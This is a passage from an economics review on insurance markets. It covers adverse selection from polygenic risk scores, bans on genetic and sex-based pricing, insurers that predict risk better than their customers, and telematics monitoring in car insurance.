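The data came from the UK Biobank, which recruited about 500,000 people aged 40 to 69 between 2006 and 2010 and holds their DNA, survey answers and National Health Service records. Azevedo and colleagues used the 446,570 participants of European ancestry whose genetic data passed their checks, because good indexes are not yet readily available for other groups. For each of seven diseases, they modelled a policy that a person buys at 35 and that pays out on a diagnosis by 65. The diseases were three cancers (breast, prostate and colorectal), type 2 diabetes, coronary artery disease, schizophrenia and Alzheimer's disease.

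They first predicted each person's risk from facts an insurer could ask about, such as age, smoking, weight, blood pressure and family history. Following industry practice, they put everyone whose predicted risk was between 0.75 and 1.25 times the average into a standard risk class, whose members all pay the same price. Then they added the index and measured how much risk varied within that class.

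Azevedo and colleagues did this for today's genetic indexes and for two assumed future ones. The weaker future index explains as much of the variation in disease risk as researchers can already attribute to commonly measured genetic variants. The stronger one explains as much as comparisons of identical and non-identical twins attribute to genes. The model treats today's index as an imprecise measure of the future one. The researchers use the Biobank data to measure how much today's index overlaps with family history and the insurer's other information, and from this they estimate what the future index would add.

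### Prostate cancer

In the Biobank sample, the average man has a 5.5 per cent chance of prostate cancer by 65, so the standard class contains men whose ordinary risk factors put them between about 4.1 and 6.8 per cent. The table gives the chances for men at the 20th and 80th percentiles of risk within that class. The last column gives the lowest implicit tax among the safest 80 per cent.

| What the men know | Variation the index accounts for | Chance at the 20th percentile | Chance at the 80th percentile | Implicit tax |
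|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary risk factors only | none | 4.4% | 6.1% | 6% |
| Today's index as well | 9.9% | 2.1% | 7.7% | 60% |
| Weaker future index as well | 18% | 1.2% | 8.2% | 87% |
| Stronger future index as well | 57% | almost 0% | 5.6% | 427% |

With today's index, a man at the 80th percentile has a 7.7 per cent chance, and men at or above that percentile average about 12 per cent. A policy paying $100,000 would cost about $7,700 to provide to him, but an insurer selling to him and everyone riskier would pay out close to $12,000 per policy. The implicit tax is calculated from the odds rather than the chances, so it comes to 60 per cent.

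The stronger future index lowers the chance at the 80th percentile to 5.6 per cent because it would place most men at very low risk and a small group at high risk. The riskiest 5 per cent would have a chance of at least 31 per cent. An insurer that could not use the index would still charge all these men the same price because it could not tell them apart.

### Seven diseases and one policy

Real critical illness policies cover many diseases, and someone at high risk of one may be at low risk of another. Azevedo and colleagues therefore also modelled one policy for men and one for women, each covering all the diseases that sex can get. The table lists the implicit tax for each policy in the standard class.

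| Policy | No index | Today's index | Weaker future index | Stronger future index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 7% | 118% | over 1,000% | over 1,000% |
| Breast cancer | 7% | 37% | 58% | 110% |
| Coronary artery disease | 6% | 18% | 65% | 134% |
| Colorectal cancer | 6% | 27% | 62% | 410% |
| Prostate cancer | 6% | 60% | 87% | 427% |
| Schizophrenia | 6% | 42% | 178% | over 1,000% |
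| Type 2 diabetes | 6% | 37% | 71% | over 1,000% |
| All diseases, men | 9% | 31% | 54% | 244% |
| All diseases, women | 9% | 27% | 46% | 146% |

Azevedo and colleagues compare these figures with Hendren's, which run from 7 to 35 per cent for people insurers accept and from 43 to 83 per cent for people they reject. With today's indexes, the combined policies fall in the first range, where markets work. With the weaker future indexes they fall in the second, where markets have disappeared, and with the stronger ones they are far above both. The highest figures deserve the least weight because Alzheimer's disease is rare before 65 and schizophrenia is rare at any age. The ordinary customer's risk is therefore close to zero, and even a small absolute difference produces a very large percentage.

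The differences between diseases depend mostly on how much the index adds to the facts an insurer already uses. Ordinary risk factors account for 37 per cent of the variation in coronary artery disease, and today's index adds 1 percentage point. For prostate cancer, ordinary risk factors account for 23 per cent, and the index adds 8 points.

By the same estimates, if insurers could not ask ordinary medical questions and charged all men one price for the combined policy, the implicit tax would be 69 per cent even if nobody had an index. For women it would be 65 per cent. Banning only genetic data, with every customer holding today's index, produces an implicit tax less than half as large.

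The implicit tax depends only on the distribution of risk, not on people's risk aversion or the cost of running a policy. Azevedo and colleagues therefore also built a small supply and demand model of heart disease cover, using estimates of risk aversion from the Health and Retirement Study. They calibrated it so that 30 per cent of people buy when nobody has an index, as in the British market. With today's index, 21 per cent buy. With either future index nobody does, because the price rises until the last buyer leaves. Today's index produces an implicit tax of only 19 per cent, so a market can shrink by more than a quarter while the tax stays within the range Hendren found among people insurers accept. Azevedo and colleagues warn that other models may give different results.

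### Why the market is still growing

Insurers sold critical illness cover widely while these indexes were improving. As many as 100 million people worldwide have it, and in a recent survey of American insurers every company reported claims at or below the level it had expected. Azevedo and colleagues attribute this to how few people have been tested. When they assumed that only 10 per cent of customers knew their index, they found little selection even with the future indexes. When they assumed 50 per cent, selection in the combined policies was just below the range for failed markets with the weaker future index and within that range with the stronger one. The single-disease policies remained at risk of failure with both.

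So the forecast depends on how many people learn their scores, which in Britain may depend on the National Health Service (NHS). According to the UK government's *Code on Genetic Testing and Insurance* (2026), a review published in March, the NHS will work with Our Future Health, a research programme that may recruit up to 5 million people, to try out risk scores that combine genetic, lifestyle and health data. Five million is roughly a tenth of British adults, close to the 10 per cent case. The government also wants a genomic service for the whole population of England by the end of the decade. The ten-year NHS genetic testing contract that began in April 2026 already includes population health work, according to PHG Foundation's *Polygenic scores and public health services* (2026).

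Earlier actuarial studies often concluded that genetic tests would cause little adverse selection. That was reasonable for the tests available at the time, which mostly looked for single-gene mutations or combined a handful of variants into a score. Suppose one person in a thousand carries a mutation that raises the chance of a claim from 5 to 60 per cent, and every carrier buys a policy while only a quarter of other people do. The average chance among buyers is then 5.2 per cent, so the price rises by about 4 per cent. Carriers also often have affected relatives, whom insurers can ask about. A polygenic index, by contrast, gives everyone a different number, including people with no family history of the disease. The older studies therefore don't contradict the new one, but experts have expected trouble from genetic tests since the 1990s and it hasn't arrived.

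Azevedo and colleagues also assume that customers combine the index correctly with everything else they know and buy insurance accordingly. People do respond to strong genetic news. Carriers of the Huntington's disease mutation were five times as likely as others to own long-term care insurance. It is much less certain that someone would respond as much on learning that their risk of prostate cancer is 8 per cent rather than 5. Huntington's carriers are almost certain to develop the disease, whereas people may forget a modest change in risk.

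Azevedo and colleagues do not say when either future index will arrive. The twin comparisons behind the stronger one assume that identical twins resemble each other more than fraternal twins do only because they share more genes. If identical twins also live more similar lives, the ceiling is too high.

Insurers could narrow the gap by improving their own predictions, but Azevedo and colleagues think this is unlikely to happen quickly. The standard formulas for predicting heart disease have changed twice since 1998 and perform about as well as before, and many blood tests become informative only once a disease has started. A person's DNA does not change after conception, so a genetic index can predict a disease decades ahead. A waiting period does little to protect the insurer against a customer who expects to fall ill in twenty years.

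The results for critical illness cover do not carry over directly to life, health and long-term care insurance, which are harder to assess. Twin studies attribute about 25 per cent of the variation in adult lifespan to genes, and an American study attributed 29 per cent of the variation in health insurance claims to them, but today's genetic indexes predict neither lifespan nor claims well.

### When both sides know the fact

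Insurers know an applicant's sex, but a law against pricing on it makes it, in effect, private information. Suppose men have a 6 per cent chance of dying during a life policy and women 4 per cent, and equal numbers buy. If both pay the same price, women face an implicit tax of 26 per cent and men face none. A ban can therefore drive women out of the market, but it cannot close the market by itself, because men will still buy at a price that matches their risk.

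Finkelstein, Poterba and Rothschild (2009), in *Redistribution by insurance market regulation*, estimated how a ban on pricing by sex would affect British retirement annuities, before Europe imposed one. Women live longer, so their annuities cost more, and a single price moves money from men to women. Buying an annuity was compulsory at the time, so men could not respond by leaving the market.

If every insurer had to sell the same level annuity to everyone, the ban would transfer 7.1 per cent of retirement wealth to each woman. But insurers can offer one annuity that pays a steady income for life and another that pays more at first and less later. People who expect to die early prefer the declining one, and people who expect to live long avoid it. This sorting reduces the subsidy from short-lived customers, who are more often men, to long-lived ones.

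With this redesign, the transfer to each woman falls to between 2.1 and 4.1 per cent of retirement wealth, depending on how risk-averse people are. Finkelstein and colleagues write that the redesign undoes up to half of the redistribution, although at the lowest level of risk aversion they tried it undoes about 70 per cent. The waste is at most 0.04 per cent of retirement wealth. If insurers can offer only annuities whose payments rise or fall at a constant rate, the transfer shrinks further and the waste rises to between 0.10 and 0.14 per cent.

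The results depend on whether people can save out of their annuity income without the insurer knowing. If they can't, insurers can separate the two kinds of customer with almost no loss by cutting payments only at very old ages, which people who expect to die early hardly mind. There is then no subsidy with or without the ban, and the ban has no effect. British insurers offered only a few simple payment patterns, most of them level and none like those in the model, so it is hard to know how much they would have redesigned their annuities under a ban. Finkelstein and colleagues also expect a ban to cause more waste where people are free not to buy. They cite two studies of American health insurance which found that fewer people had cover after such bans.

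Europe later adopted the policy they had modelled. A 2004 directive required insurers to charge men and women the same prices but allowed exemptions where statistics justified a difference. In March 2011, in a case brought by the Belgian consumer group Test-Achats, the European Court of Justice struck down these exemptions for new contracts from 21 December 2012. The Association of British Insurers had forecast in a research paper, ABI (2010), that a single price for both sexes would leave women worse off in motor and life insurance and men worse off in pension annuities.

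The effects of the rule are hard to measure because the people who stood to lose had almost two years' notice. A woman who wanted life insurance could buy it before the deadline and keep the old price, so a comparison of buyers before and after would mix selection with the timing of purchases. Insurers could also use other facts correlated with sex. The European Commission's guidelines on the ruling let them keep using factors that affect risk in their own right, and gave engine size as an example, even though men tend to drive more powerful cars. A flexible model with enough such facts could recover much of the price difference that the ban removed. This would shrink the redistribution but also reduce adverse selection, since prices would again be closer to each customer's cost.

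### The law on genetic data

The newest ban is Australia's *Treasury Laws Amendment (Genetic Testing Protections in Life Insurance and Other Measures)* (Federal Register of Legislation, 2026), which took effect for life insurers on 8 October 2026. They may not ask for genetic test results or use them to decide whether to insure someone or on what terms. The ban also covers relatives' results and whether a person has taken a test or plans to. Its definition of genetic testing includes polygenic indexes and tests of proteins or other markers meant to predict a future disease. Customers need not disclose any of this. Insurers may still use the name of a disease that a doctor has diagnosed, even if a genetic test helped with the diagnosis.

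Before this, according to the Senate Economics Legislation Committee, Australian insurers followed a 2019 industry agreement that let them ask for test results only when the customer wanted cover above certain amounts. The government replaced it with a ban because it believed people were delaying or avoiding tests for fear of losing affordable insurance. One advantage of the old limits was that they stopped people with bad results from buying very large policies without disclosing those results, which is now possible.

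The Australian law makes an exception for results that customers volunteer. An insurer may use such a result with the customer's written consent, as long as this does not put the customer at a disadvantage. People with good results can therefore ask for a lower price while people with bad results stay silent. Suppose half of 100 customers have had a test, which divides them equally into people with a 2 per cent chance of a claim and people with an 8 per cent chance. The other half are untested and average 5 per cent. On a policy paying 100,000, the single price is 5,000. If the 25 people with good results leave the pool for a price of 2,000, the price for the other 75 rises to 6,000 to cover their average expected claims. The untested customers now pay 1,000 more although their risk has not changed, which gives them a new reason to take a test. The law does not require insurers to offer such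 discounts, so whether they do depends on competition. The minister must review the law every five years and look for unintended consequences.

The United Kingdom relies on a voluntary code between the government and the Association of British Insurers. Insurers may ask for only one predictive result, the test for Huntington's disease, and only when someone applies for more than £500,000 of life insurance. They have not applied to add another condition in over 20 years. The code sets a separate limit of £300,000 for critical illness cover, and 99 per cent of these policies are below that limit, according to the UK government's *Code on Genetic Testing and Insurance annual report 2024*. Results that people obtain only through research, which will include many of the scores from Our Future Health, are exempt whatever the amount.

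British insurers told the government they worry about customers knowing more than insurers do. Most of their policies fix the terms at the start, and some run for 50 years or more, so an insurer that misjudges its customers cannot correct the price later. The code also depends on the distinction between diagnostic tests, which explain symptoms a person already has, and predictive tests, which concern a future disease, and that distinction is becoming hard to draw. The government has promised to review both definitions and to collect evidence on whether fear about insurance puts people off being tested. That evidence matters because encouraging testing is the main argument for the code and for the Australian ban.

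In the United States, the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 covers health insurance but not life, disability or long-term care insurance, according to Progress Educational Trust's *Australia bans life insurance providers from using genetic data to restrict coverage*. Some states have added their own bans. Health insurers on the individual market already cannot charge sick people more, so the federal ban adds little adverse selection there. Where a state has no ban, life insurers may use test results, so customers hold less information that insurers lack, but someone who learns of a high risk before buying a policy may be charged more or refused. Canada and France prohibit insurers from using genetic information, while the Netherlands and Sweden generally ban it but make exceptions for large policies or particular diseases.

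Azevedo and colleagues argue that a simple ban may sometimes leave everybody worse off than another policy would. If the market for critical illness cover disappears, the ban does not help people with high genetic risk, and people with low risk lose their insurance too. As with other kinds of risk classification, the alternatives are basic cover for everyone, or genetic pricing with compensation for people with bad results. Both cost public money, and the case for either is not obvious while most customers remain untested.

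### The law on external data and algorithms

Rules on other kinds of data mostly restrict how insurers use predictions and leave the facts available to them. Colorado passed the best-known American example in 2021. It covers data from outside the application, such as credit records or shopping habits, and the models that use them. Insurers may not use such data in ways that harm a protected group, for example people of one race, more than the data's link to insurance losses justifies. They can therefore still use a predictor that tracks claims, so the law should cause less adverse selection than a flat ban. It also requires insurers to check whether their models predict losses partly by acting as proxies for race. New York's insurance regulator issued similar guidance in 2024.

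California went further for motor insurance. Proposition 103, which voters approved in 1988, requires premiums to depend mainly on a driver's safety record, yearly mileage and years of experience, and insurers there may not use credit history. Because the law requires drivers to carry a minimum of cover, any selection is more likely to appear in how much optional cover they buy or which company they choose.

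The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 lists systems that assess risk or set prices for individuals in life and health insurance among its high-risk uses. Motor and home insurance are not on the list. The Act requires high-risk systems to meet standards for data quality, documentation and human oversight, but it doesn't forbid any rating factor, so it affects selection through the cost of compliance. If that cost makes a detailed model too expensive for a small insurer, the insurer's prices will reflect fewer of the differences between its customers.

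Since January 2022, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority has barred home and motor insurers from charging a renewing customer more than an equivalent new one. Insurers had used models to predict which customers would stay despite a price rise. Losing that prediction need not cause adverse selection, because a customer's loyalty is not the same as their risk. Australia's disability discrimination law lets insurers treat people differently where that is reasonable, but under the 2026 amendments, different treatment based on protected genetic information is never reasonable. An Australian life insurer may therefore still be able to justify using a model based on a customer's weight, blood pressure and diagnosed illnesses, but not one that uses a polygenic index to the customer's disadvantage.

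## When the insurer predicts better than the customer

So far, any private information about risk has belonged to the customer, who either knew something the insurer could not see or held a test result the insurer could not use. But an insurer can also use statistics to understand a customer's risk better than the customer does. People know how much they drink and exercise, but few know how these habits combine with the rest of their health to affect their risk, which an insurer can estimate from records on a million customers. Brunnermeier, Lamba and Segura-Rodriguez (2026) call this case inverse selection in their paper *Inverse selection*, and ask which policies the insurer would sell and how much it would let customers find out.

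The economist Michael Spence uses a similar name for a different effect, in which firms can now tell apart people they once had to treat alike (*A Reverse Adverse Selection Effect Enabled by Big Data*, 2021). This is the ordinary case of an insurer catching up with what its customers know.

### One trait the customer knows and one that nobody sees

In the model, each customer has two traits. One is lifestyle, disciplined or indulgent, which the customer knows and the insurer cannot easily check. The other is a physical vulnerability, such as a tendency to inflammation, which nobody can observe in a particular person. Both sides know how common each trait is, but only the insurer knows the correlation between them, which it has learned from patterns in purchases, medical care or data from wearable devices. Customers cannot learn it from their own experience.

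Suppose half of all customers are disciplined rather than indulgent, and half of all customers are vulnerable. A disciplined customer without the vulnerability has an expected loss of $1,000. An indulgent lifestyle adds $100 and the vulnerability adds $200. What can be inferred about a customer's risk from their lifestyle then depends on the correlation between discipline and vulnerability.

| Correlation | Vulnerable share, disciplined customers | Vulnerable share, indulgent customers | Expected loss, disciplined | Expected loss, indulgent |
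|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 100% | 0% | $1,200 | $1,100 |
| −0.5 | 75% | 25% | $1,150 | $1,150 |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | $1,100 | $1,200 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 75% | $1,050 | $1,250 |
| 1 | 0% | 100% | $1,000 | $1,300 |

Indulgent customers are riskier than disciplined ones when the correlation is above −0.5, and less risky when it is below −0.5. At exactly −0.5, lifestyle does not predict risk.

### The benchmark: everybody knows the correlation

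A policy has a price *p* and pays a share *x* of the customer's loss. The customer's well-being, measured in money, is

*w* − *p* − (1 − *x*)*μ* − (*η*/2)(1 − *x*)²,

where *w* is wealth and *μ* is the expected loss. The third term is the expected loss the customer still has to bear, and the last is a penalty for uncertainty. The number *η* is larger when losses vary more or the customer dislikes risk more. The insurer's profit on the policy is *p* − *μx*.

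If *η* is 1 and money is measured in thousands of dollars, a customer without cover bears a penalty of 0.5, or $500, and will pay up to $500 more than their expected loss for full cover.

Suppose there is only one insurer, everybody knows the correlation is 0.5, and customers still know their own lifestyle. The insurer could sell full cover to everyone at $1,550, the most disciplined customers will pay. It would make $500 on each disciplined customer and $300 on each indulgent one, or $400 on average. Each indulgent customer would have paid $1,750, and so keeps $200 that the insurer would like to have.

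The insurer can get some of it by selling a cheaper policy with less cover, meant for disciplined customers, and raising the price of full cover. The smaller the cheap policy, the less it tempts indulgent customers. The most profitable share of the loss for the cheap policy to pay is

*x* = 1 − (1 − *q*₁)Δ/(*ηq*₁),

where *q*₁ is the share of customers who are disciplined and Δ is the gap between the two expected losses. With *q*₁ at 0.5, *η* at 1 and Δ at 0.2, the cheap policy pays 80 per cent of the loss. It sells for $1,320 and full cover sells for $1,590. The insurer makes $480 on each disciplined customer and $340 on each indulgent one. The general formula for average profit is

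*η*/2 − (1 − *q*₁)Δ + (1 − *q*₁)²Δ²/(2*ηq*₁),

which gives 0.5 − 0.1 + 0.01 = 0.41, or $410. The first term is everything that full cover is worth to customers above its cost. The second is the discount that indulgent customers can demand because they know they are riskier, and the third is what the insurer wins back by shrinking the cheap policy.

Profit is highest, at 0.5, when Δ is zero. This happens at a correlation of −0.5, where every customer has an expected loss of $1,150 whatever their lifestyle. The insurer can then sell everyone full cover at $1,650 and keep the whole $500 difference. At any other correlation, customers' knowledge of their lifestyle is worth something, and the insurer has to pay for it.

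### What the insurer hides

Suppose only the insurer knows the correlation. It would like to offer the best pair of policies for each value. But the cheap policy in that pair pays 80 per cent of the loss when the correlation is 0.5 and 70 per cent when it is 1, so a customer who understands the insurer's reasoning can work out the correlation from the policies on offer. Offering the same pair at every correlation would hide this information, but that pair would seldom be the best one.

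In the model, the insurer chooses in advance which policies it will offer at each correlation. Customers know this plan and update their beliefs correctly when they see the offer. Brunnermeier and colleagues prove that under the best plan, the insurer makes the same offer across a range of correlations that includes the peak, chosen so that the average correlation within it equals the peak value. Outside the range, the insurer makes a different offer for each correlation, which reveals the correlation to customers.

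If all correlations from −1 to 1 are equally likely, the insurer hides those from −1 to 0, whose average is −0.5. A customer who is offered full cover at $1,650 learns only that the correlation is in that range. On average, they then can't infer anything about their risk from their lifestyle, and they pay the full price. When the correlation is above zero, the insurer offers tailored pairs such as the one in the benchmark.

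The insurer cannot hide more without losing the benefit, because a wider range would have an average above −0.5, and indulgent customers would again realize that they are probably the riskier ones. Outside the range, the insurer prefers to reveal the correlation, because it earns a little more by tailoring. It earns $452.50 when the gap in expected losses is $100 and $372.50 when the gap is $300, an average of $412.50. It would earn $410 if customers believed the gap was $200 in both cases.

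Averaged over all correlations, the insurer earns $443 per customer if everybody knows the correlation, $453 if it never reveals anything and $455 with the best plan. With these numbers, knowing the correlation privately is worth about $12 per customer, or less than 3 per cent of profit. The gain is small because the customers in this version are very good at statistics.

### Customers who believe the insurer, or never update

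Brunnermeier and colleagues also consider a gullible customer, who believes whatever correlation the insurer claims and infers nothing from the offer. Suppose the true correlation is 0.5 and the insurer claims it is −1. Disciplined customers think their expected loss is $1,200 when it is actually $1,050, and indulgent customers think theirs is $1,100 when it is actually $1,250. The insurer sells disciplined customers a policy that pays 115 per cent of the loss for $1,794 and sells indulgent customers 75 per cent cover for $1,294. Its average profit is $471, compared with $410 if everyone knew the true correlation. Disciplined customers end up about $98 worse off than if they had bought nothing.

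In the paper's general result, the insurer always claims one of the two extreme correlations, depending on the true correlation. That result does not hold for every set of numbers. In this example, the insurer could earn even more, a profit of $500, by claiming a correlation of −0.5 and selling everyone full cover at $1,650. The proof does not account for this option. A false extreme claim can be more profitable when expected losses differ much more than they do here.

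A naive customer infers nothing from the insurer's statements or offers and always assumes the average correlation, which is zero here. Such customers believe that indulgent people are riskier. If the true correlation is −1, the opposite is true, and the insurer sells the indulgent customers 110 per cent cover and the disciplined ones 80 per cent. It earns $462.50, which is $10 more than if everyone knew the correlation. But if the true correlation is −0.5, it earns only $456 instead of $500, because it cannot persuade customers that lifestyle doesn't matter. On average, the insurer still earns more than it would if it did not know the correlation.

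In these examples, the people with the lower expected loss buy the most cover. Villeneuve (2000), in *The Consequences for a Monopolistic Insurance Firm of Evaluating Risk Better*, had already found this pattern in a model of a single insurer that judges risk better than its customers. Villeneuve gave two reasons to avoid classifying customers too finely: information destroys opportunities for insurance, as Hirshleifer had argued, and customers become distrustful when they know the insurer is better informed.

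### A rival without the data, and forced disclosure

Governments could respond by encouraging competition or by making insurers publish what they know. Brunnermeier, Lamba and Segura-Rodriguez (2026) compare the two in *Supplementary appendix to Inverse Selection*. Under competition, an insurer without the data offers the policies that would be best at the average correlation, and the informed insurer has to leave customers at least as well off as those policies would. Under disclosure, a regulator forces a single insurer to reveal the correlation.

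With the numbers used so far, indulgent customers would gain $90 from the rival's policies, so the informed insurer must match that. One price for full cover now suits both groups when their expected losses differ by $90, which happens at a correlation of −0.05. The insurer therefore hides the correlation whenever it is between −1 and 0.9, and sells everyone in that range full cover for $1,605. The table gives averages per customer over all correlations, and each row adds up to $500 apart from rounding.

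| Arrangement | Insurer's profit | Customers' gain | Lost because some have partial cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| One insurer, free to hide the correlation | $455.42 | $39.17 | $5.42 |
| The same insurer with an uninformed rival | $451.05 | $47.90 | $1.05 |
| One insurer, forced to reveal the correlation | $443.33 | $50.83 | $5.83 |

Competition and forced disclosure both help customers and reduce the insurer's profit, but only competition raises the sum of customer benefit and profit. Under competition, the insurer hides more information, and people who cannot tell whether they are high-risk all buy full cover. Forced disclosure makes lifestyle informative again, so the insurer goes back to reducing the cover it offers low-risk customers.

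In this example, disclosure reduces the total by only 42 cents per customer, while moving about $12 from the insurer to its customers. A government that cares mainly about customers would choose disclosure, since they gain about $3 more from it than from competition. The result for competition also assumes that the rival's offer is not too generous. Brunnermeier and colleagues suggest that teaching customers how insurers use their data may protect them better than publishing the data.

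### Several insurers that all know more

Even when every insurer knows more than the customer, competition may not pass the benefit on to customers. *Competition between insurers with superior information* (Villeneuve, 2005) studies insurers that all know the customer's risk perfectly. Full cover at a price equal to the expected cost is always one possible outcome, but in others insurers charge everybody the same price and make a profit.

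*Pretending Ignorance Is Bliss* (Abrardi, Colombo and Tedeschi, 2025) models two insurers who each have an imperfect prediction of whether a customer's surroundings are safe or dangerous. Their predictions can differ, and the customer has none. In one kind of outcome, both insurers make the same offer whatever they have predicted, and neither gains by undercutting the other.

For example, homeowners might have a 10 per cent chance of losing $10,000 in a safe area and a 30 per cent chance in a dangerous one. Half of all areas are dangerous, and two insurers each have a model that is right 80 per cent of the time. An insurer expects to pay $1,400 if its model classifies the area as safe and $2,600 if the model classifies it as dangerous. Homeowners expect to lose $2,000 and will pay up to 40 per cent more than that, or $2,800, for insurance. Both insurers charge $2,700 and split the market.

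If one insurer cuts its price to $2,650, homeowners may take this as a sign that its model has classified the area as safe. They then expect to lose only $1,400 and will pay no more than $1,960, so the insurer would have to charge $1,960 to sell anything. If its model classified the area as safe, the insurer would make $560 on every homeowner, which is less in total than $1,300 on half of them. If the model classified the area as dangerous, the insurer would lose money. The price therefore stays at $2,700, although the average claim is $2,000.

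This depends on homeowners seeing a discount as a sign that their risk is lower than they thought. If they took the cheaper offer regardless, an insurer could charge $2,690 and win the whole market, and competition would push the price down. So customers can end up paying more when they consider what insurers know.

In the other kind of outcome, each insurer's offers reveal its prediction. A customer who compares the offers then knows more than either insurer did when making them, which creates ordinary adverse selection. If both insurers predicted that the customer is low-risk, the customer pays a fair price but gets only partial cover. If they disagree, the insurer that predicted low risk sells full cover at a profit. The inefficiency remains even when the predictions are almost perfect, which is the main difference from Villeneuve's result.

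Abrardi and colleagues conclude that better data need not destroy risk pooling or insurers' profits. They accept that this holds only under fairly restrictive conditions, including that there are not too many insurers.

### Monopoly, promises and two traits

The main model of inverse selection has a single insurer, which is an exaggeration, though many markets are concentrated. According to Abrardi, Colombo and Tedeschi (2019), in *The Gains of Ignoring Risk*, an earlier version of their paper, one insurer has at least half the market in 46 per cent of American metropolitan areas. The extension with a rival assumes that one insurer has the data and the other has none, but real rivals differ by degrees, as Cosconati, Xin and colleagues (2026) found among Italian car insurers in *Competing under Information Heterogeneity*.

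The insurer must also keep to its plan after it learns the correlation, and this assumption is harder to accept. In the example, an insurer that finds a correlation of 0.5 is supposed to reveal it and earn $410. If it instead offered full cover at $1,650, customers would assume the correlation was below zero and buy the policy, and the insurer would earn $500. Customers who expected this would stop trusting the $1,650 offer, and the plan would fail.

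In a 2020 draft of *Inverse selection*, Brunnermeier, Lamba and Segura-Rodriguez required the insurer to have an incentive to be truthful. Under that requirement, the insurer usually offered at most two sets of policies, and forcing it to disclose the correlation could raise welfare, unlike in the 2026 version. In later work that they describe as ongoing, they find that an insurer that cannot make binding promises gains much less from its knowledge, but only if customers update their beliefs perfectly. A pricing formula filed with a regulator might serve as such a promise, at least until the insurer files a new one.

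Having only two traits, each with two values, is less of a problem. Brunnermeier and colleagues argue that with more traits the insurer would still hide what it knows wherever this makes customers' own information useless. But this requires a point where that information is useless. If an indulgent lifestyle added $300 to the expected loss instead of $100, indulgent customers would be riskier at every correlation, and no such point would exist. They show that an insurer facing well-informed reasoners would then reveal everything and earn nothing from its secret. Few smokers can believe that smoking makes them a better risk than other people. The theory therefore fits facts whose effect is uncertain even in direction, such as an unusual diet, better than the main facts on an application form.

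### What data could check

Brunnermeier and colleagues list several predictions but report no test of them.

- If customers reason well, insurers should offer a few standard sets of policies instead of varying them finely with risk.
- If customers infer nothing from what insurers offer, the people least likely to claim should have the most cover.
- Competition between insurers with unequal data should increase cover, while rules that force disclosure need not.
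- Customers who reason well should change their beliefs about their own risk when a new set of policies reveals something.

The first two predicted patterns would be hard to attribute to inverse selection. Insurers also have simpler reasons to sell only a few standard policies, such as the cost of designing and explaining more. A negative correlation between cover and claims could also come from advantageous selection, as in American long-term care insurance. The last prediction is more distinctive, and an insurer could test it by randomly varying the policies it offers and asking customers to estimate their own risk before and after seeing them.

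Evidence that insurers know more than their customers is mostly indirect. It includes Whaley and Franco's finding that past claims predicted medical spending best among the datasets they compared. Abrardi and colleagues cite a 1999 study of American life insurance by John Cawley and Tomas Philipson, who found no significant link between prices and risk and conjectured that insurers might be better informed than their customers. Abrardi and colleagues also note that insurers collect useful facts they do not use in pricing, such as the British annuitants' postcodes, though fear of regulators could also explain this. Hendren's results suggest that people who are already ill know more than insurers do.

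More direct evidence that customers misjudge risk includes the crude answers in the survey that Hendren used. In a 2013 study of deductible choices, Levon Barseghyan and colleagues found that households behave as if small chances of a claim were much larger than they are. The households' choices alone cannot show whether they overestimate the chance or know it and give it too much weight. The difference matters because an insurer can correct a mistaken estimate by publishing the true figure, but not a tendency to give small chances too much weight.

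People also misunderstand the policies themselves. Benjamin Handel and Jonathan Kolstad surveyed employees' knowledge of their health plans and found that gaps in that knowledge helped predict which plans they chose. Someone who is unsure what a plan covers is unlikely to work out a correlation from its price, so the naive customer is more realistic than the perfect reasoner. None of these studies measured whether people misjudge how their own traits are correlated, which is the mistake that inverse selection depends on.

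## Driving data and competition between insurers with unequal predictions

An insurer learns a limited amount about a driver from application forms and past claims, and its rivals can collect most of the same facts. Telematics, which uses a sensor in the car or an app on the driver's phone, also records how far, how fast and at what hours the person drives. The insurer normally needs the driver's agreement to collect these data, and other insurers cannot look them up as they can an accident record.

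### A discount in return for driving data

Jin and Vasserman (2021), in *Buying Data from Consumers*, studied the first major driver-monitoring programme in American car insurance. New customers could plug a small device into their car that recorded their mileage, night driving, high speeds and hard braking for up to six months. Everyone who joined got a discount on the first six months, averaging 4.6 per cent. The insurer then turned each driver's record into a single score and used it to adjust all later premiums. It told customers the average and range of these adjustments but not how it calculated them, and it kept the scores private.

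The data covered more than a million drivers in 22 states between 2012 and 2016, with their characteristics, cover and claims. Jin and Vasserman also used public price filings to calculate what the insurer's five largest competitors in each state would have charged the same person on the same day. They looked only at liability insurance, which is required by law and pays for harm to other people. The average driver paid $380 for it every six months and made about one claim every ten years.

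### Safer drivers or safer driving?

Drivers who finished the programme made fewer claims than those who stayed out. They may have been better drivers to begin with, or may have driven better because the insurer was watching. Because monitoring stopped after the first period, Jin and Vasserman could compare the same drivers with and without it. The table gives liability claims per 1,000 drivers in each six-month period, before adjustment for differences between the groups.

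| Group | First six months | Each of the next two periods | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored in the first six months | 32 | 39 | +7 |
| Never monitored | 45 | 44 | −1 |

The small fall among unmonitored drivers reflects whatever else changed over time, such as the weather. Subtracting it from the change among monitored drivers, a method called difference-in-differences, gives a rise of 8 claims per 1,000 when monitoring ended. After adjusting for the facts the insurer used to set prices, Jin and Vasserman put the rise at 9, so claims were 23 per cent lower during monitoring than after it. Monitoring lasted only 142 days on average, and their estimate for a full six months is a reduction of about 30 per cent.

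In the first period, monitored drivers made 14 fewer claims per 1,000 than unmonitored drivers with the same characteristics. Safer driving while monitored accounts for 9 of these (64 per cent). The other 5 reflect hidden differences in risk. Drivers who chose monitoring were already safer than their price implied, so selection into the programme was advantageous. The monitoring scores also predicted claims after the device was removed. In the second period, the best-scoring 20 per cent of drivers made about 60 per cent fewer claims than unmonitored drivers, and the worst-scoring 20 per cent made about 40 per cent more.

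The method assumes that the two groups' claims would have changed by the same amount without monitoring. Jin and Vasserman had no claims data from before the drivers joined the insurer, so they repeated the comparison on later periods, when nobody was monitored, and found no difference in how the groups' claims changed. A harder problem is that monitoring may have permanently improved some drivers' habits, which the method would count as a difference in who joined. A test using earlier speeding records found no sign of this.

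The 30 per cent figure applies only to people who finished the programme. About 27 per cent of those who started dropped out, nearly all in the first two months, when they could leave without penalty and the insurer was telling them what discount to expect. Those who stayed may have found it easiest to drive well, so a compulsory programme would probably have a smaller effect.

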